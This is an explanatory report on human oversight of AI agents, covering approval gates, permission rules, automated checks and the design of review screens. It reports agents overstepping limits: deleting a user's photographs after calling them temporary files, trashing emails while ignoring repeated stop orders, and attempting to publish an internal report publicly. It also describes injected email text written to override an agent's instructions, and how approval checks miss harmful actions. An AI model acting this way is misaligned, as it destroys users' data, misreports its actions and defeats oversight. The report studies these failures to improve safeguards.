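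Users could set the rules themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants without a software background choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced approval prompts in a simulated day from 18 to an average of 10.9, but left most of the difficult decisions for later. Yan describes a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The categories may be an equally important cause, because three of the four included both actions that the user's task required and actions that went beyond it, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for every action in them.

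Software can also learn the rules from a user's earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a model on the choices of 205 people to predict whether a user would let an agent share a piece of data. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the requests it was most confident about. The other requests could go to the user. But the model predicts what people would permit, and Wu and colleagues found that people often permit too much or too little.

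### The approval gate

An approval gate is software between the agent and its tools that holds an action until a person approves or rejects it. The case of Davidov's lost photographs shows what each step has to do.

1. **Propose.** The model writes a request that names a tool and a target, such as "delete" and a folder. At this point it is only text, and nothing has happened to the folder.
2. **Hold.** The gate receives the request and checks it against the rules. It passes on a harmless action, blocks a forbidden one, and keeps any other waiting.
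3. **Describe the consequence.** The gate inspects the target and tells the user what will happen: "Permanently delete 15,000 photos. They will not go to the Trash." It should not rely on the agent's description, which in Davidov's case was "temporary Microsoft Office files".
4. **Decide.** The user allows or refuses the action, and the gate treats silence as a refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject either the single action or the whole approach, since an agent that may not delete a folder one way could try another.
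5. **Execute.** The gate runs exactly the action that the user saw. If the agent changes the target, or the folder's contents have changed in the meantime, it has to ask again.
6. **Log.** The gate records the request, the description, the decision and the result somewhere the agent can't alter. Without such a record, nobody can work out afterwards what to restore.

Yan built a working gate that covers part of this. A language model labels each tool's likely consequences from its name and description, and ordinary code then applies the user's rules. If several rules fit, the strictest applies. If the labelling fails or the model is unsure, the decision goes to the user, just as mammograms that the Swedish software could not analyse went to two radiologists.

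The model was tested on 100 unseen tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. It agreed with human annotators on the main action for 90% of them and on the full list of actions for 69%. A dangerous tool mislabeled as harmless could run without an approval prompt. The gate also labels tools rather than individual requests, so its labels can show that a tool deletes files but not that the files in a particular request are family photographs. The third step would need code that checks the actual target.

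### Why the hold must be outside the model

An agent can act without approval when the requirement to get it exists only as an instruction in the chat, as happened with Summer Yue's emails. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, her setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails from her real one. Screenshots on developer Simon Willison's blog show her typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands.

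Yue blamed the compression of the conversation but wasn't certain it was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it, but this doesn't settle the cause because her question had just restated the rule.

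The case for a gate is the same whichever explanation is right. An instruction in the chat is only one of many pieces of text that influence the model's output. Compressing the chat history can remove it, another instruction can outweigh it, and an attacker can send an email containing text written to override it. A gate that blocks delete commands from reaching the mail server without a recorded approval works the same way in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

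Afterwards the agent wrote the approval rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents survive compression, which makes the rule harder to lose. The rule is still text for the model to read, and nothing forces the model to follow it. The same article reports that commenters told Yue about a plain "stop" message hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they were right, it might have halted the agent where her longer orders did not, because the software would have acted on it directly.

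The gate must also be the agent's only way to act. A confirmation step on the "delete email" button achieves little if the agent can delete the same emails with a terminal script or has the account's password. It is safer to keep the password in the gate and give the agent no other connection to the account. This guarantees that someone is asked, but they may still approve a harmful action.

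## Do people catch an AI agent's harmful actions when asked to approve them?

People often approve an AI agent's harmful actions, even when a prompt shows them what the agent is about to do. In one experiment, more than a thousand testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. In a smaller experiment with plainer prompts, people asked to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Both experiments used simulated work, so neither reliably shows how often people would catch harmful actions in a real job.

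### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the larger experiment. Claude Code is a programming agent that, by default, used to ask for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful ran if the tester approved.

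The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check in which a language model allows or blocks each action, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the tester or only the check stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
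|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they rarely stopped a command that the check had missed.

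Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, which makes it hard to judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also had nothing at stake, since wiping a disposable test environment does no real damage, and a tester who understood this might have approved such a command without being careless. People guarding their own files would probably refuse more often, but even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve about 60% of the dangerous commands.

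The experiment also estimated only the share of errors that the reviewer stops (c in the review formula). It didn't estimate the share of good actions that the reviewer spoils (f), so someone who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

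### What users approve at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of single actions. People evidently do push back when they have an opinion about what they are asked to approve. However, many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since users can reject a plan because they want the work done another way.

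Checking the plan also doesn't replace checking the actions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers relied heavily on an agent's plan to judge what it had done. But an agent's actions can differ from its plan. Davidov's agent proposed deleting temporary files and then deleted his photographs.

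Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For those users, most of the agent's actions may go unreviewed unless an automated check reviews them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated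 check.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who approve by hand may work on riskier systems or use the agent differently. The percentages are also shares of the sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. For example, 24 such sessions would be 2.4% of 1,000 flagged automated sessions but 6.3% of 380 flagged manual ones. The grades also depend on a model's judgment.

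### Approving each action or setting rules

Yan's preregistered experiment, also from August 2026, tested people without a software background on everyday actions described in plain language. Each of the 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

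One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already screened the actions, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set the "allow", "ask" or "never" rules described in the previous section.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
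| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules had a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with screening, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

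The screening model sent every unrequested action to a person, but participants in that group approved 46% of them. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions in every group, so participants may not have realized that the model had flagged these actions.

The rules failed mainly because most of them were set to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. The 35 people with rules faced 245 unrequested actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 produced prompts. Participants approved 133 of those 199 (67%), while people who had no rules and were prompted for every action approved 40%.

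Part of this gap arises because the actions that participants had ruled out never reached the prompt stage. But that can't explain why the rules group blocked less in total, since the total counts those actions as blocked. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. This can't be tested with Yan's data, and participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control.

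Participants also sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, they had said what the assistant should do in several example cases. In 56 instances, a participant had answered "never" to an unrequested action and later saw a prompt for it because of an "ask" rule, and participants approved the action in 24 of them.

Yan assigned the first participants to the three groups at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the people assigned at random, the rules group still blocked 25 points less than the group asked to approve every action (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits don't explain the result. However, this comparison includes only 16 people from the rules group.

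Unrequested actions are not always harmful. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that they were away. Excluding the airport call, this group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. These figures measure how strictly people kept the assistant to its task, which only partly reflects how well they catch harmful actions.

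The two experiments differed in too many ways to show that plain prompts raise the catch rate from 14% to 60%. Yan's participants had little to do besides supervise during an 11-minute session, and seven of the 18 actions they supervised were unrequested. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of other work and saw only one dangerous command.

### Looking at the agent's work

A more careful reviewer would inspect what the agent has done, rather than just read the approval prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who were free to do this. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

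The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. One participant's last task had no usable result. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did some checking beyond the required tests, so most of the failures weren't due to a lack of effort. But much of this checking couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this. A programmer had to read the code closely, or try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

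In 35 cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. They were also overconfident. For 34 of the 43 defects that remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% figure applies to this set of defects and not to programmers' performance in general.

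An agent that browses websites leaves a long record of steps and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people read such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which shows its plan and every action, and asks for approval before irreversible steps.

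In one task, participants used an AI agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Participants found the full record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

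Shorter summaries had a different weakness. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process can still include a mistake in one step, such as reading the price for the wrong day, and a summary of the steps hides it.

In the last of the three studies, the researchers tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary record. But overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. By the 77% figure, people using the new display accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared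 with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks contributed, because one appeared beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded that requirement as met.

All of these people were reviewing work the agent had finished. People might catch mistakes earlier by watching the agent as it works, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did so, and when they did, they usually skimmed. Most of them worked at one company and gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch.

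Supervision can still be worthwhile. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people oversaw an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favor. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of these designs, but some still worked, and supervising narrowed people's attention and increased their mental effort.

### Why harmless prompts lead to missed harmful ones

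Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned, correctly, that nearly all approval prompts are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each prompt properly takes 15 seconds. A user who gets 100 prompts a day would see a dangerous command about once every ten working days, and catching it would take more than four hours of reading. Approving without reading almost always saves time, and the user could go days without any sign that it is a mistake.

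Two processes make this worse. One is the rare-target effect, known from research on visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. A baggage screener who almost never sees a weapon tends to decide sooner that a bag is clear. The effect may be larger or smaller for approval prompts, which are lines of text rather than cluttered X-ray images.

The other is habit. Approving an action lets the work continue at once, while refusing interrupts it and may leave the user with a problem to solve. After enough repetitions, users click "approve" automatically when the box appears, whatever it contains. Approval fatigue can therefore develop even if the user doesn't feel tired.

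The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits both explanations, and the experiment can't separate them. When a dangerous command came after 50 harmless prompts, it was rarer as a share of the prompts seen so far, and people also had a stronger habit of approving.

Fatigue within a session also can't be the main reason that testers did so badly, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on. That rate rose by about 12 percentage points later in the session. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have understood the command or may have assumed that the test environment made it safe.

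In the Python study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That one correct task may have been enough to make them less attentive again, but those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that each approval requires the user to understand the task as an expert would, remember the agent's earlier steps and foresee the consequences, all while pursuing their own goal. They also argue that long use of AI weakens these skills, so supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. This second claim extends Bainbridge's point about operators losing practice. The experiments described here lasted minutes or, at most, a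 few hours, which is too short to test it.

### Handing approval to an automated check

If people approve nearly everything, a program could make most of the decisions instead. Anthropic describes its own check, which skips review for edits inside the user's project and for actions that only read files. For most other actions, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and decides whether the user authorized it. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken one could sway the decision. The review starts with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower assessment that reasons through the case.

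Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real ones in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The complete check blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The slower assessment therefore removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more overreaching actions through.

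In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The check might do worse on those.

The check is attractive anyway, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions and ten are harmful. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a person asked to approve every action would stop one or two of the harmful ones, and the check would stop about nine. At its measured false-alarm rate, the check would also block about 40 harmless actions. Those blocks usually cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

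The check has also stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. For example, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, an agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in late October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

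Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then sees prompts in the sessions where something may be going wrong, which should make each prompt more worth reading. But people in Yan's screening group saw a short list of prompts, most of them for unrequested actions, and still approved nearly half of those actions.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior and considers the automated check an improvement, but notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about attackers hiding instructions in material the agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about such attacks. He prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm. Yan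 cites independent tests in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

The check adds a great deal of protection for people who have turned approval prompts off or who approve by reflex, but Anthropic concedes that its 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for those who read every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that this will work only if users read those few requests more carefully than the rest.

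## How can the review step be designed so that people catch more errors?

Reviewers catch more errors when a wrong answer is easy to check and easy to reject. Making them think harder before they decide can also help, but it seems to make them reject some right answers too. There is less evidence for other measures, such as planting test errors.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think before continuing, like the checklists that doctors and pilots use. The simplest one for AI advice is to hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. Reviewers then base their first judgment on the case instead of the AI's suggestion, and they can look again wherever the two answers differ.

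Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 online workers. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

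These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did far worse than people with no AI. When the AI was right, the averages imply accuracy of about 67% with a forcing step and 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. In the review formula, the steps raised both c and f. At those rates, and if all mistakes count equally, they would reduce errors only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough because the loss on right answers is estimated from rounded averages.

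The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. In general, the more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the review screen users prefer may therefore miss more errors.

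Later results are less encouraging. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. On questions the AI got wrong, participants' first answers were right 203 times, but they changed 94 of these to wrong answers after seeing the suggestion, so recording an answer clearly doesn't make people stick to it. The counts imply that participants' accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time. Everyone answered alone first, so the study can't show how much that step helped.

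In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions about an AI's plan helps people catch errors. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

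Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but in their statistical model, which adjusts for participants' characteristics and the task, those questions were associated with lower accuracy than having no questions. The raw results point in the opposite direction, so the study is weak support for either kind of question.

Forcing steps have had mixed results in medicine without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in test cases, and another in which training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

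Alternatively, the AI can comment on the person's reasoning instead of recommending an answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated investment task. Participants who wrote down their reasons and received comments made slightly better decisions, but with more mental effort. The study had only 21 participants, and they were evenly split on which version they preferred, so the approach is promising but not established.

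### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation might help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong. It can also make the AI seem generally competent, so people trust the answer more without examining the reasons.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

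| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

The researchers had told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which suggests the students would have done much better by always following it. That figure is only a rough guide to the AI's accuracy on these puzzles, because it averages the test scores of two different AI systems. A second study, with 100 students, also found no significant gain from adding explanations to the AI's answer.

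The third study had a very different result. In it, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that got six of them right.

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
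| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations rejected fewer of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people.

The effort needed to check the AI's advice could explain why the results differ. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting advice only if the explanations make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A student can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question. To check a written explanation of a visual pattern, the student has to translate it back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar,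 but their studies also differed in the AI models and explanations used, so they can't isolate the cause.

Suppose an AI reads a 90-page contract and reports that either side can end it with 30 days' notice. A link to the clause lets the reviewer compare it with the AI's answer in seconds, while an explanation of how the AI reached its conclusion doesn't save much reading. But if the AI has overlooked an exception 40 pages later, the link makes the answer look right, and the reviewer would have to search more of the contract to find the mistake.

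A full explanation can reduce over-reliance on AI more than a partial one that leaves some of the work to the person. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check a full explanation quickly in these tasks, so there was little to gain by withholding part of it.

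More material to check doesn't guarantee a better check either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) paid 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers could do online research over several weeks, and half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its claims. The questions gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their own research, even when the answers were wrong.

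The wording of the AI's advice also affects whether people catch its errors. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged what it had found, without a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. Flags probably also influence people less when the AI is right, so they suit decisions that reviewers can make well without help.

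### The effort of rejecting an answer

On many review screens, a reviewer can accept an answer with one click but must explain why or supply the right answer to reject it. This gives reviewers who are unsure, tired or in a hurry a reason to accept.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 participants to check AI-extracted figures against tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Everyone could accept a figure or flag it as wrong, but some participants also had to type the correct value when they flagged one. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

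A screen can avoid this problem by letting the reviewer flag a figure with one click and leaving the correct value for someone else, or the same person, to find later. The flag stops a wrong figure from taking effect, but someone still has to correct it. If flags pile up faster than people can deal with them, managers may start to discourage flagging, which would bring the original problem back.

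A bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect in the same experiment. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate. A manager could consider this when choosing reviewers, but skeptics might reject too many correct answers from a very accurate AI.

### Planted errors

Airport security software tests whether screeners are paying attention by inserting a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. If the screener lets it through, a message shows what they missed. The software records each screener's hits and misses.

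The same procedure could work for AI output. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs a month and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. The employer may never learn how many of the 20 the reviewer caught, because nobody else knows which outputs were wrong. If the employer adds 20 outputs with known errors, it can estimate c from the reviewer's results on those. The added outputs also double the number of errors the reviewer sees, which should make errors feel less unusual, and the reviewer finds out at once about each added error they missed.

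A catch rate estimated from only a few planted errors is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. At 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. Employers should combine results from several months or several reviewers before drawing conclusions. The rate applies only to the kind of error planted. Catching obvious typos doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a missing exception in a contract. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted cases.

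It is less certain that planted errors make reviewers more attentive to real ones. In the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, which suggests that seeing an error makes people more careful for a while. But when Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three tables all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, both groups later performed about the same. Planted errors also make it possible to tell reviewers what they missed, which neither study tested. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis gives some reason to expect such feedback to help, but does not prove it.

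Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and any that the software fails to remove could take effect. Anthropic's coding experiment avoided that risk by changing only the text on the screen.

### A second reader

If two readers each miss 20% of errors, 4% (20% × 20%) will get past both only if their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reader missed is no harder than usual for the second to catch.

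Suppose two people check an AI's work without conferring, and the work contains 200 subtle errors and 800 plain ones. Each reader misses 80% of the subtle errors (160) and 5% of the plain ones (40), or 20% of the total. Both readers miss 128 of the subtle errors (80% × 80%) and two of the plain ones (5% × 5%). That leaves 130 errors uncaught, or 13%, more than three times the 4% (20% × 20%) expected if their misses were independent.

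Readers miss the same errors when they have the same training or see the same misleading suggestion. A second reader who can see that a colleague has already approved an answer may barely check it. The second reader should therefore decide without seeing the first reader's decision or, where possible, the AI's answer. A second reader with different expertise or sources of information may add more than one with the same background.

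The organization also needs a rule for what happens when readers disagree. The table below assumes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and readers who each miss 20% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one corrects it. The table also assumes that readers make mistakes independently, which makes every rule that uses more than one reader look better than it would be in practice.

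| Rule | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Two readers, either can reject | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Two readers, both must reject | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 10 | 7 | 17 |

If either reader can reject an output, fewer of the AI's errors get through, but total errors go up because the readers reject so many correct outputs. This rule suits an agent's dangerous actions, where a needless refusal does little harm. For a diagnosis, where accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one can hurt the patient, adding a third reader is much better, and that reader would need to review only about 118 of the 1,000 cases.

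Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved people's reliance on AI advice, citing two studies. The main drawback is the extra labor, which is why the Swedish breast screening trial kept two readers for only a small share of mammograms.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade applies to reviewers too. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may no longer notice when an important clause is missing. The article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. It is an opinion piece and does not measure how much skill is lost.

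A 2025 study of colonoscopy clinics in Poland reported that doctors working without AI found precancerous growths less often after their clinics began to use it routinely than before. If AI caused the fall, the doctors had come to depend on it for something they used to do well alone.

The before-and-after study did not include similar clinics that went without AI over the same period, so the researchers could not rule out that the patients had changed or that the doctors had become busier. The study also measured how well doctors searched with the AI switched off, which is a different skill from noticing that its suggestion is wrong. The loss is plausible and the result is a reason to monitor it, but the size of the effect on review is unknown.

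When reviewers practice without AI on live cases, those cases lose the AI's help. Employers can partly avoid this by using past cases with known answers. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer might also keep them in practice, since they do the whole task each time. That would be another reason to use this step, whose immediate benefits are uncertain.

### A worked review screen

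An accounts clerk has to decide whether to pay a $48,000 invoice from a regular supplier. The supplier's bank details have changed, and the company may not get the money back if a fraudster sent the new ones. An AI system has compared the invoice with the company's records and failed to notice anything wrong with the email announcing the change. The review could go like this:

1. **Decide first.** The clerk sees the invoice, the order, the delivery record and both sets of bank details, and chooses "pay" or "hold". The AI's findings are not yet on the screen.
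2. **Check the findings.** The screen then lists what the AI found, with a link to each source and no recommendation: "Amount matches the order. Goods arrived March 2. New account number, received by email March 9." The clerk opens the email and sees that the sender's address is one letter different from the supplier's.
3. **Object with one click.** Pressing "hold" stops the payment. A colleague then calls the supplier on the phone number already on file, so the clerk doesn't have to find the correct account.
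4. **Get a second decision.** Another clerk decides without seeing the first clerk's choice or the AI's findings. The payment goes out only if both approve, because a needless hold costs just a phone call.
5. **Plant test cases.** The company occasionally adds a false invoice with altered bank details. The software blocks the payment whatever the clerk decides, and tells the clerk straight away whether they caught it.
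6. **Practice without AI.** Once a month, the clerks check a batch of old invoices with the findings switched off.

The evidence for these steps varies:

| Step | Evidence that it helps people catch errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Mixed: less over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but no better accuracy overall | Time, and some right answers lost |
| Links to sources | Some, where they make checking easy | Can make an incomplete answer look complete |
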